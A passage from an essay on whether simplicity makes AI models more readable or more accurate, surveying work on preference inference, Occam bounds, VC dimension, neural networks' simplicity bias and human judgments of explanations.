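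Another suggestion is to keep the powerful format and look for what many good hypotheses have in common. If an AI has a concept of a strawberry, it should keep that concept after learning quantum field theory. The concept should therefore appear in many hypotheses that fit the data, while the wiring of a particular hidden computer should appear in only a few. This narrows the search for human concepts, but the person who suggested it did not claim it was enough to find them.

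### Separating what someone wants from their mistakes

Readers of a model often want to know what an agent in it is trying to do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a preference for short descriptions can answer this. They divide a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner, which contains all the person's biases and errors, turns those values into actions. An observer sees only the resulting policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows this policy perfectly, so further observation cannot help.

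Suppose Ann pays for a gym but spends her evenings watching television. Most people would say that she wants to be fit but procrastinates. Armstrong and Mindermann's "degenerate" accounts fit her behaviour just as well. In one, Ann wants nothing and just acts as she does. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly. In a third, she always picks the action she values least.

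These strange accounts are almost as short as the shortest possible account. Suppose the shortest combination of planner and reward that reproduces Ann's behaviour takes a million bits. Running it produces her policy, and an additional program of perhaps 200 bits can turn that policy into any of the three accounts. For example, it can give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. Each account therefore takes at most 1,000,200 bits. The result assumes a programming language in which such operations are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that it fails in a sufficiently contrived one. Including running time in the measure of simplicity does not help exclude these accounts, because the additional program adds little running time.

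The same method can turn a sensible account of Ann's behaviour into its opposite. If we reverse the sign of her reward, so that she wants to be unfit, and give her a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward, her behaviour is unchanged and the description grows by only a few bits. An assistant that adopted this account would try to make her unfit, for example by hiding her gym shoes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is much longer than the degenerate ones, but they call this a conjecture. A sensible account has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and the same person's judgments can change with the order of the questions. Philosophers and economists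 have also failed to find a simple way of deriving someone's wishes from their behaviour.

Critics replied online that this shows only that the sensible account is long, and that it might still be the shortest available. If Ann's brain contains something like a wish to be fit and a tendency to procrastinate, describing those two things could be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. The degenerate accounts would then have to include that description plus 200 bits of their own, so Occam's razor would correctly favour the sensible account.

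The critics also thought the same argument would imply that Occam's razor is useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists divide the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, and a degenerate division could put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a reason to treat physics differently. If two physical theories will always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which is more probable. But it matters a great deal which account of Ann her assistant believes. This difference is smaller than it looks, because physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, which they can't learn from a list of actual events.

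The critics are right that nobody has shown the sensible account to be longer. But even if it is the shortest, the margin may be very small. If reversing both signs takes ten bits, simplicity favours the sensible account of Ann over its opposite by about a thousand to one. Choosing a programming language that handles minus signs differently could easily reverse a ten-bit difference, and with it the conclusion about what Ann wants.

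If Ann says that she ought to be at the gym, the degenerate accounts can explain that as they explain everything else, because speaking is also behaviour. Her words are evidence of her wishes only if we assume that she means them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and say that people must share some of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

Looking inside the agent could also help, as one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples shows. Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that she will. Two different programs could therefore produce the same decision. One estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above one half, while the other estimates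 them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are below one half. A reader can easily tell the programs apart if names such as "card estimate" are accurate.

### What simplicity needs before it can make a model readable

Designers who want a readable model have to provide several things that the data and a length penalty don't. The easiest to provide is a language built around concepts readers already have, which the designers must choose before the search begins. They may also have to reward clarity even when it makes the model longer.

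Making sure that the parts of the model keep their intended meanings is harder. If the format is powerful enough to contain a computer, readers need to test what each part does. They could remove the atoms labelled as a diamond from the simulated state and check whether the diamond disappears from the predicted camera image while everything else stays the same. In a model that relied on a hidden computer, this change might have no effect or ruin the whole prediction. Such tests require people to decide in advance what a correct response would be, and a model could still pass every test they thought of and fail elsewhere.

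Readers also need ways to work out a theory's consequences, because reading a system's rules is often not enough to predict its behavior. To know what an agent is trying to do, they also have to decide what counts as a mistake.

Some of these additions reduce accuracy. Restricting the language so that it cannot encode a computer also prevents it from expressing some true theories, and a strong preference for familiar concepts makes it harder to discover better concepts.

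## The view that simplicity is worth having even if nobody reads the model

People who hold the third view don't need these additions, because they don't expect anyone to read the model. They claim that a simple model predicts more reliably, is easier to check, and is less likely to have hidden goals, which its designers didn't specify and don't see in its outputs. The claim about prediction is the oldest, and a well-known theorem seems to support it.

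### A guarantee for short rules

Suppose a program learns a rule for recognising spam from 10,000 labelled emails. The rule's training error is the fraction of those emails it gets wrong, and its true error is the fraction it would get wrong among all emails from the same source. The training error is usually lower because the program picked the rule to fit those emails, and the theorem limits the difference between the two errors.

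It requires a code for rules that somebody fixed before seeing the data, in which no rule's code begins another's. If the m examples are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least 1 − d, every rule in the code satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2m)]

where L is the rule's length in bits.

For a single rule, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, shows that the probability of the training error being more than ε below the rule's true error is at most e^(−2mε²). We then allow each rule a failure probability of d × 2^−L, which is smaller for longer rules, and solve for ε to get the square root in the formula. The weights 2^−L add up to no more than one, so the probability that the limit fails for at least one rule is no more than d.

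With d = 0.05, the formula gives these margins:

| Length of rule | Margin with 10,000 examples | Examples needed for a margin of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.02 | 1,400 |
| 100 bits | 0.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 | 97,000 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.59 | 960,000 |
| 8 million bits | above 1 | 770 million |

If a 100-bit rule gets 2% of the training emails wrong, the limit on its true error is about 8%. Limits calculated this way fail for at most one training set in twenty. The limit for a 10,000-bit rule is useless because it is above 50%, the error rate of tossing a coin. The last row of the table is for a neural network with a million weights at eight bits each.

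Coin tosses also show why a rule's length matters. Suppose 1,024 people each write down a different prediction for ten tosses. One of them is bound to get every toss right, so that person's success is no evidence that they can predict the next ten. If only one person makes a prediction and gets all ten right, luck is a much worse explanation. There are at most 2^L rules of L bits, so few rules are short, and a short rule that fits the data well is less likely to do so by luck than a long one that fits equally well.

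### Few rules or simple rules

This argument doesn't require the few competitors to be simple. Shalizi (2010) illustrates this in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* with a deliberately absurd example. Suppose we number all possible rules and consider only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, there are 168 such primes. A rule with a true error of 1% has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of getting all 1,000 examples right. The probability that any of the 168 rules is that bad and still fits perfectly is therefore below 1%.

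Most of these rules are extremely long. If the list puts shorter programs first, the rule for m = 7 is already about 2.3 million bits long, but the guarantee is as good as for 168 short rules.

These rules do have short descriptions, such as "the rule numbered 7^(7^7)", but the theorem doesn't depend on that. Shalizi notes that an equally sparse random set of rules would do just as well, and most rules in a random set have no short description of that kind. Their descriptions are short only in a code that points to entries on the list, and anyone can choose such a code for a favourite rule before seeing the data. The theorem is therefore about what Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity, and it supports Occam's razor only if we have some other reason to put simple rules on the list.

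Judea Pearl had reached the same conclusion in 1978. After deriving guarantees for rules with short descriptions, he wrote that simplicity was only incidental to the guarantees and that any other set with the same number of rules would have given the same results.

### Herrmann's anti-Occam algorithm

Much of the later argument concerns "Occam algorithms", which Blumer and colleagues introduced in 1987. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) defines them as algorithms that, given m examples of a true rule ℓ bits long, quickly find a rule that fits every example and takes at most ℓ^c × m^α bits, where c is at least 1 and α is less than 1. The rule may get longer as examples are added, but its length must grow more slowly than their number. Finding the shortest rule can take an infeasible amount of computation, so Blumer and colleagues required only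 this looser condition. They proved that any algorithm meeting it can reach any desired accuracy with a manageable number of examples.

Daniel Herrmann replied in 2020 that the proof uses only the number of rules the algorithm can return. He described an "anti-Occam" algorithm that considers the same number of rules but takes the most complex ones available. It needs no more examples than the Occam algorithm, so he concluded that Occam algorithms give no support to Occam's razor.

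Keinath-Esmail and Louis object that there may be no most complex rules. Even if the number of rules is finite, each rule can have infinitely many descriptions, just as a programmer can lengthen any program by adding steps that do nothing. Keeping only the shortest description of each rule would solve this, but for some kinds of rule nobody knows a fast way to find that description.

Their more important objection is that a small set of rules is no use unless it contains one that fits the data. An Occam algorithm can raise its limit on length until it reaches the true rule, while someone who considers only rules with Shalizi's strange numbers has to know in advance that the true rule is among them. Herrmann had argued that Occam algorithms also need a hidden assumption, that every set of rules contains something close enough to the truth. Keinath-Esmail and Louis answer that the length limit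 in the definition is never below ℓ, so it always leaves room for the true rule.

They nevertheless agree with Herrmann's conclusion. Length is a convenient measure for organising the search, but any other whole-number measure with a lowest value could do the same. They also discuss Board and Pitt's 1990 theorem that an Occam algorithm can learn many of the classes that can be learned efficiently. They think this makes Occam algorithms sensible to try when little is known, but not better than the alternatives. Shalizi, who sympathises with much of their response, considers Herrmann's algorithms well defined but dependent on how we write the rules down, and adds that this is equally true of Occam algorithms.

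The remaining argument is for searching in some order that eventually reaches every rule. This requires only the weak bias toward short rules that any prior over infinitely many programs has, so the search could still start with a particular rule a million bits long.

### Domingos and the opposite view

In 1999 Pedro Domingos argued that simplicity helps people understand a model but does not make it more accurate, which is nearly the reverse of the third view. According to *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024), he accepted the version of Occam's razor that recommends simpler models because simplicity is desirable in itself, but rejected the version that recommends them because, of two models with the same training error, the simpler one will probably have the lower true error.

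His main reason was the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a program is given the answers to 64 yes-or-no questions and has to predict the 65th. For every possible world in which the 65th answer is yes, there is another with the same first 64 answers in which it is no. Averaged over all these worlds, every method is right half the time, including choosing the simplest rule. So for every subject where simpler rules predict better, there is another where they predict worse.

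Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, argues that a program should choose the weakest rule that fits the data, meaning the one that excludes the fewest possibilities, rather than the shortest. Bennett proves that this maximises the probability of success if all tasks are equally likely, and tests it on small problems in binary arithmetic. Each operation had 16 correct input and output strings, and the program saw some of them. After seeing 14 strings for addition, it recovered the whole operation in 68% of trials when it chose the weakest rule and in 24% when it chose the shortest. For multiplication the figures were 46% and 21%. With only six strings for addition, the two methods were about equal, at 11% and 10%.

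These are toy problems, and a rule's length is the number of basic statements it contains when written in a logical language that Bennett designed. A different language could change which rule is shortest. The assumption that all tasks are equally likely is also hard to defend, since the tasks people care about are probably a small and unusual selection. But the experiment is a useful counterexample to the idea that the shortest rule must be the safest guess.

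### Sterkenburg's defence

Sterkenburg accepts most of these criticisms but defends the narrower claim that it is better to choose from a simple class of rules. He measures a class's simplicity by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way.

Suppose each rule calls a mango good if it is softer than some threshold. We can choose a threshold that gives either answer for a single mango, but no threshold makes the harder of two mangoes good and the softer one bad, so the VC dimension is one. If we also measure colour and allow any straight line on a chart of softness and colour to separate good mangoes from bad ones, the VC dimension rises to three. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, and if the VC dimension is infinite, no method can guarantee learning.

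The VC dimension does not depend on the language in which we write the rules. It can also differ greatly from the number of adjustable parameters. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite because they can oscillate fast enough to produce any labelling of a suitable set of points, however large.

Sterkenburg argues for simplicity as a means to a learning guarantee. Someone who wants one should express what they already believe as a class of rules with the lowest VC dimension they can honestly defend. The guarantee is only that they will find nearly the best rule in that class, though that rule may still be bad. If good mangoes are neither very hard nor very soft, for example, no single hardness threshold will identify them well. A class with only one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but choosing it means deciding the answer before seeing any data. Structural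 risk minimisation partly automates the compromise between keeping the class simple and including a good rule. It considers a series of increasingly rich classes and chooses the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for the richness of its class.

This defence doesn't assume that the world is simple, which is its main advantage over most others. But it gives no reason to prefer a short rule to a long one, because a class of rules can be as simple as possible even if its only member is a billion bits long.

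### Deciding with more than one hypothesis

A rule that predicts well may still be a poor basis for a decision. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, consider "simplicity" too vague to guide decisions and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They also ask why a scientist should choose one hypothesis when several fit the evidence. In 1953, Milton Friedman advised economists to choose one, though he admitted that the choice had to be partly arbitrary. Dominitz and Manski would rather report what each plausible hypothesis predicts.

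Their work on missing data shows how much an estimate can depend on an assumption. Recent election polls in the United States often have response rates below 2%. Suppose 2% of a sample responds and 52% of those people support a candidate. If we assume nothing about the others, her support in the whole sample could be from about 1% to 99%. The simplest assumption is that the people who didn't respond resemble those who did, which gives 52%. Collecting more responses at the same rate would not test this assumption. The guarantee for short rules doesn't help either, because it requires the examples to come from the population we want to know about.

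A weaker assumption might be that support among the others is within five points of 52%. The answer would then be between about 47% and 57%, so her campaign would know that she might be losing.

Scientist AI would average over many theories instead of choosing one. This answers part of the objection, but Dominitz and Manski also criticise averages that rest on a prior with little credible basis. One example they criticise is Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Dominitz and Manski admit that nobody has a uniquely best way to choose when the environment is unknown. Someone who rejects a simplicity prior still has to weigh the possibilities somehow.

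In *Occam's Razor* (2016), another of his notes, Shalizi is just as doubtful that simpler theories are more likely to be true, and thinks experience plainly contradicts the idea. He prefers the philosopher Kevin Kelly's proposal that the razor is a guide to inquiry, because choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence leads to the truth by a shorter route, even if the truth is complicated. Suppose a physicist is counting the kinds of particle that exist. If she always guesses the number found so far, she changes her mind only when a new kind turns up. If she guesses higher, she may have to drop the extra kinds for lack of evidence and then add them back later. Shalizi concedes that the theorems supporting the proposal so far depend on definitions of "complexity" and "faster" that are not fully convincing.

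### The simplicity bias of neural networks

Neural networks predict well even though they break the classical advice. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that made this hard to ignore. They replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones, and ordinary networks learned the random labels almost perfectly. The class of rules these networks can learn is therefore far too rich for the classical guarantees to apply. Yet when trained on the correct labels, the same networks also did well on new images, and they did only slightly worse when Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual techniques for discouraging complicated solutions.

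Researchers call this benign interpolation, because the network fits its training data exactly with little harm to its accuracy on new data. Belkin and colleagues found a related pattern in 2019. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as in the standard textbook account, until the model is just large enough to fit every training example. If it grows further, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

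One explanation is that networks have a preference for simple functions that nobody deliberately gave them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this by changing the strength of the preference. (Louis, who co-wrote the response to Herrmann, is also an author.)

They began with functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 yes-or-no answers, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how short a standard compression method could make its list of answers. Simple functions came up far more often. The probability of a function roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity, which is close to the 2^−L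 prior, even though nobody had built that prior into the network.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations until the networks made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions agree with any given 64 answers, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. Networks with the usual bias made far fewer errors than those with the weaker bias when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complicated.

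Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and the weaker bias doesn't reduce each function's probability fast enough to offset this, so complicated functions together still have most of the probability. The usual bias almost exactly cancels the growth, so the network is about equally likely to start at any level of complexity.

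In another test, the team discarded every result above a set complexity limit. Raising the limit steadily increased the random learner's errors, as classical theory predicts. It hardly affected the network with the usual bias, which seldom learned complicated functions even when the limit allowed them.

Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 small photographs. Networks with a weaker bias toward simplicity made more errors on new images. When the team corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, which made the target more complicated, the usual bias helped less.

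Changing the bias is a better test than observing that successful networks are simple. Wider starting weights could also affect training in other ways, but the team partly checked for this. For the small functions, they multiplied the measured prior by how well functions of each complexity fit the data, and the result predicted fairly accurately what trained networks would learn. The image networks were too large for that calculation. The team also found no way to make the bias much stronger than usual, so the experiments don't show whether a stronger bias toward simplicity would help.

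In these experiments, the function is simple, meaning the list of answers the network gives. The network that computes it still has ten layers of weights that nobody can read. If the bias explains why networks predict well, it does so without making them easier to understand, which is what the third view would lead us to expect.

### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that this is an explanation yet. They find that in most accounts of benign interpolation, researchers identify a property that training favours, such as small weights, smoothness or low Kolmogorov complexity, call it simplicity, and assume that simplicity is good for prediction. In the classical theory, a theorem supports that assumption, but it applies to classes of rules, while the new accounts are about individual models. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparably general theorem that connects an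 individual model's simplicity to its success on new data. They argue that researchers rely on the familiar name "Occam's razor" instead of such a theorem.

The guarantee for short rules gives each rule a limit based on its own length, so it may look like such a theorem. Researchers have recently used related guarantees to obtain meaningful limits for real networks by compressing them after training. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these limits are tight only if the networks that fit the data are also compressible in the chosen code. That depends on the data, so proponents have to appeal to the large amount of structure in real data sets.

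This is a fair reply if we want to know why networks succeed in general. It matters less to someone who already has a network. They can measure its training error and compressed length, and if both are low, the limit holds without any assumption that the world is simple. But they have to choose the code before seeing the data and use the network only on data from the same source.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the missing step. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, although this applies less to internet text, which nobody arranged for that purpose. They also discuss more local explanations, such as Batterman and Woodward's 2025 proposal that photographs share particular statistical regularities which deep networks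 are well suited to find. Such an explanation would have to be made separately for each subject, and the regularity might not count as simplicity.

Mingard's experiments are compatible with this criticism. The usual bias helped when the target was simple but not when it was complicated. Keinath-Esmail and Louis conclude that the open question is why the data we care about are so simple.

### When the simplest pattern stops holding

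These guarantees all assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. If the source changes, a preference for simplicity can be harmful, because the simplest pattern in the training data may exist only because of how the data were collected.

In their 2020 paper *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues showed that a network can rely on a simple feature and ignore a more complex one that predicts the class equally well. They joined pairs of images, with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck, so a network could use either part or both. After training, the team shuffled the digits so they no longer matched the class, and accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. When they shuffled the vehicles instead, accuracy hardly changed.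 The networks had ignored the vehicles, although they could learn to tell cars from trucks when the digits were absent.

The right amount of simplicity bias may depend on the task. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney and colleagues argued in 2025 that the bias comes from the ReLU, a common component that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. They consider networks built from ReLUs close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. The ReLU cannot be the only source of the bias, since Mingard and colleagues found a very similar one in networks that used a different component and ordinary starting weights.

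A system that averaged over rules with a 2^−L prior would also be vulnerable. Suppose the rule about vehicles takes 100 bits more than the rule about digits, and both fit every training image. The vehicle rule then has 2^−100 times the weight of the digit rule. More images of the same kind would not change that ratio, but images in which the digit and the vehicle disagree would. If the digit rule gives the correct label of such an image a probability of one in a thousand, and the vehicle rule gives it a probability of nearly one, each image raises the relative weight of the vehicle rule by a factor of about 2^10, so ten of them would make the two weights about equal.

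## Whether people understand and check simpler models better

Anyone who knew that Shah's networks relied only on the digit could have predicted that they would fail once the digits stopped matching the class. People who hold the first view hope that reading a model will let them foresee such failures. Some of the relevant experiments with human readers test whether people prefer simple explanations. Others test whether simplicity helps people predict what a model will do or notice its mistakes, which they may be unable to do even with an explanation they like.

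### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked 48 students to imagine being a doctor on an alien planet, treating a patient with two symptoms. Some students had to choose the most satisfying explanation for the symptoms when one disease caused both and two others each caused a different one. Of these students, 96% chose the single disease that caused both. The other students chose between two diseases that each caused both symptoms, and 92% chose the more common one.

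Preferring one disease may be sensible. If all three diseases are rare and about equally common, an alien is more likely to have one than two. Of the students who chose Tritchet's syndrome, 39% gave probability as their reason and another 39% said one disease was enough. Only 17% mentioned simplicity.

In later experiments in the same paper, people learned how common each disease was. They still chose the single disease until the pair was about four times as likely. Suppose one alien in 100 has Tritchet's syndrome, one in five has Morad's disease, and one in five has a Humel infection. If the last two are independent, one alien in 25 has both, four times as many as have Tritchet's. A factor of four is two bits, so these people behaved as if an extra cause added about two bits to an explanation.

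A two-bit penalty on the two-disease explanation is reasonable when nobody knows how common the diseases are. But known frequencies already reflect how unlikely it is to have both diseases at once, so adding a penalty counts that twice. When Lombrozo made it completely clear that the pair was more probable, people stopped preferring the single-disease explanation.

How simple an explanation seems also depends on which causes people count. A patient who has lost weight and feels tired might have a poor appetite and insomnia, or she might have depression that has caused both. The second explanation has three causes instead of two, but leaves only depression unexplained. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) found that people preferred the second. This is encouraging for Scientist AI, whose designers expect its theories to contain shared causes of this kind.

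People do not always prefer simple explanations, however. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2019) gave 544 adults one simple and one complex explanation. The preference for simplicity was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects, as in Treda's case. It was modest when one cause competed with two that jointly produced a single effect, and in a third arrangement people preferred the complex explanation. They may have had a good reason, since simple explanations often fit the data less well, as Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) point out in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*.

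All of these experiments measured which explanation people preferred. They did not measure any of the three kinds of understanding.

### Seeds and flower beds

Bayesian comparison penalises flexible hypotheses, as the coin example showed. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people apply a similar penalty by eye. They showed 202 people, in four groups of about 50, a screen with two shapes and ten dots. The shapes represented flower beds and the dots represented seeds from a single flower. People had to decide which bed the flower was in.

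In one version, one bed was a single point and the other was a line. The flower could have been anywhere along the line, so the line was the more flexible hypothesis. If the seeds were equally far from both beds, a Bayesian would choose the point. The full Bayesian penalty for flexibility has four parts, and the team estimated how strongly people responded to each. A score of 0 means people considered only how close the seeds were, and a score of 1 means they applied the ideal Bayesian penalty.

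| Part of the penalty | What it depends on | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | How many numbers are adjustable, such as the position along a line | 4.7 |
| Robustness | How the shape curves near the point that fits best | 2.2 |
| Boundary | Whether the best-fitting point is at the end of the shape | 1.1 |
| Volume | How long the shape is | 0.2 |

People penalised an extra dimension far more than they should have, and almost ignored a shape's length. Those whose scores were further from 1 tended to make more mistakes, especially in the version that tested dimensionality. In a second experiment, people still leaned toward the simpler shape even when told to choose whichever shape was closer to the seeds. Artificial neural networks lost this bias when their training rewarded choosing the closer shape.

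A reviewer of the paper asked whether these scores show a preference for simple shapes, and noted that the experiment used only four pairs of shapes. The team replied that when both shapes fit equally well, people choose the simpler one more often. They added that two of the four penalties vary from trial to trial even with the same shapes. They agreed, though, that a wider range of shapes would be worth testing.

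Another reviewer doubted that people could calculate some of the penalties on the spot, particularly volume, and wondered whether people respond most to the penalties that are easiest to calculate. The team answered that volume is fairly easy to calculate in this task because it depends only on the length of the line. If so, it is surprising that people paid so little attention to it.

### Simple or merely easy

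Endress (2023), in *In defense of epicycles*, explains many such results differently, arguing that people prefer what is easy to process and that simple explanations often happen to be easy to process. For instance, if Treda has one disease, we can remember both symptoms as a single unit. A diagnosis of depression likewise lets us remember a patient's appetite and sleep problems together, even though it adds a cause.

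Endress gives examples in which formal simplicity does not match what people find easy. People notice that a figure is symmetrical more readily than they notice that it consists of two identical copies side by side, although symmetry requires the extra step of reversing one copy. Long division is hard for people and easy for computers. People can rotate a solid object in their minds with little trouble, but a computer needs considerable processing power to do the same.

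The length of a pattern's description doesn't always explain how hard the pattern is to learn. Seven-month-old babies who have heard "ledidi" and "wijeje" react to "bapopo" as more familiar than "babapo", so they have learned that the last two syllables match. Adults failed to learn this kind of pattern when it involved parts of speech, as in "town, leg, choose" (noun, noun, verb), even though they could tell nouns from verbs and learn other rules about their order. The pattern takes equally few symbols to state in both cases.

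The history of astronomy suggests the same thing. Ptolemy's model put the Earth at the centre, with the planets moving on circles whose centres moved on other circles. A Sun-centred model is simpler on many measures, and astronomers had known of one for centuries. But they calculated with a ruler and compass, which made combinations of circles a very efficient way to find a planet's position.

I think Endress is right that a length penalty in an arbitrary language is a poor guide to what people find easy. The examples don't rule out a better measure, which Endress says would need a list of the operations that human minds use. Such a measure would be close to description length relative to what people already know, but nobody has a complete list of these operations.

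Simple things are usually easy too, so it is harder to say whether ease explains all of the preference for simplicity. The flower beds are a partial exception, because people penalised a line heavily even though it is hardly more difficult to picture than a point.

### When longer rules seem more plausible

Explanations of alien diseases are much tidier than the rules that machine-learning programs find in data. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested real learned rules in five online experiments, collecting 2,958 judgments from 390 people. People had to choose the more plausible of two rules, and many of the judgments compared a short rule with a long one that covered a similar number of cases.

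Two rules for identifying poisonous mushrooms illustrate the choice. In the team's data, all 2,160 mushrooms with a foul smell are poisonous, as are all 2,192 with a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. The first rule is much easier to apply, but the second describes the mushroom more fully.

In the first experiment, which collected 1,002 judgments of 158 pairs of rules, people showed no general preference for short rules. The correlation between length and plausibility was close to zero for rules about traffic accidents and films. It was positive for rules about the quality of life in cities (0.20) and mushrooms (0.37), where people tended to find longer rules more plausible.

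One possible cause is the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. 85% of people said it was more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. The longer description sounds more like Linda, but it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

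The comparison with rules is imperfect because preferring the longer rule is not always a fallacy. An extra condition makes a rule apply to fewer mushrooms, but those mushrooms may be more likely to be poisonous.

Some people may also have misunderstood "and", since someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party doesn't mean only people who are both. In the second experiment, participants first answered questions testing whether they understood "and" in its logical sense. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms.

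People also found a rule about cities more plausible if it contained at least one condition they considered highly relevant, and a longer rule has more chances to contain one. Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that people favour conditions they recognise. They used links between Wikipedia articles to estimate how well known each condition was, but found no reliable connection between this estimate and plausibility.

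The most worrying result is that people preferred rules with a higher percentage of correct answers and ignored the number of films each rule covered, even when they saw both figures. For example, one rule classified English-language films as bad and was right about 518 of 995 films, or 52%. Another also required the film to date from 2010, and was right about 29 of 55, or 53%. A percentage based on 55 films can easily be off by seven points through luck alone. Longer rules usually cover fewer cases, so ignoring the number of cases favours the rules whose success is most likely to be luck.

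Earlier studies of people reading models had conflicting results. As Fürnkranz and colleagues recount, Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people answered questions about larger models more slowly and less accurately. But in 1993 Kononenko reported that medical experts rejected the rules from one learning program because they were too short, and preferred a display with a weight for every attribute. In a 2011 study of 100 students, Allahyari and Lavesson found that larger models seemed easier to understand when the subject was familiar and harder when it wasn't.

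The results conflict partly because Huysmans measured whether people could use a model, while the medical experts judged whether it was an acceptable account of their patients. A doctor may reject a one-line rule precisely because it is easy to understand and leaves out things she knows are important.

### What slows a reader down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of complexity make a model harder to use. They wrote sets of rules by hand and varied one feature at a time. The rules recommended food or medicine to aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. They recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long over any answer.

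In three tasks, participants worked out what the rules would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules, and decided whether its correctness would change if one fact about the alien changed. These tasks measure how well people can predict a model, but not how well they can notice that it is wrong about the world, because the rules were the only source of information about the aliens.

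The table gives the estimated extra time for a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 second |
| One more item in each recommendation | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Defining the concepts separately, by name | 13 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

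New concepts slowed people most, and repetition had no reliable effect. Length had a statistically reliable effect in only one of the two settings (recipes according to the paper's text, though its results table points to medicines). None of these changes reliably affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy first, so any difficulty showed up as extra time.

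These results count against the expectation that compression produces readable models. Repetition gave these readers little trouble and new concepts gave them the most, but a compression program removes repetition by introducing new concepts. People were faster when the same concept stayed inside a longer line than when it was named and defined separately. Ruthenis's chain of small definitions would require a reader to learn a great many names.

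But participants used each set of rules for only one question, whereas a scientist who learns what a gene is will use the concept for decades. A definition that takes ten seconds to read may save hours later. Lage and colleagues also suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, which highlighting could fix.

There is also some evidence that simpler models are easier to understand. To check whether an odd number of five switches are on, a program can list the 16 combinations that qualify, or it can use eight short rules that build up the answer through three intermediate concepts. Fürnkranz and colleagues expect the second version to be easier to follow. They cite a 2017 experiment by Schmid and colleagues, in which people used small logic programs to answer questions about family trees. The experiment partly supported the idea that programs are easier to understand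 when their structure makes them shorter, but giving the intermediate concepts meaningful names did not consistently help people answer faster.

### Predicting apartment prices

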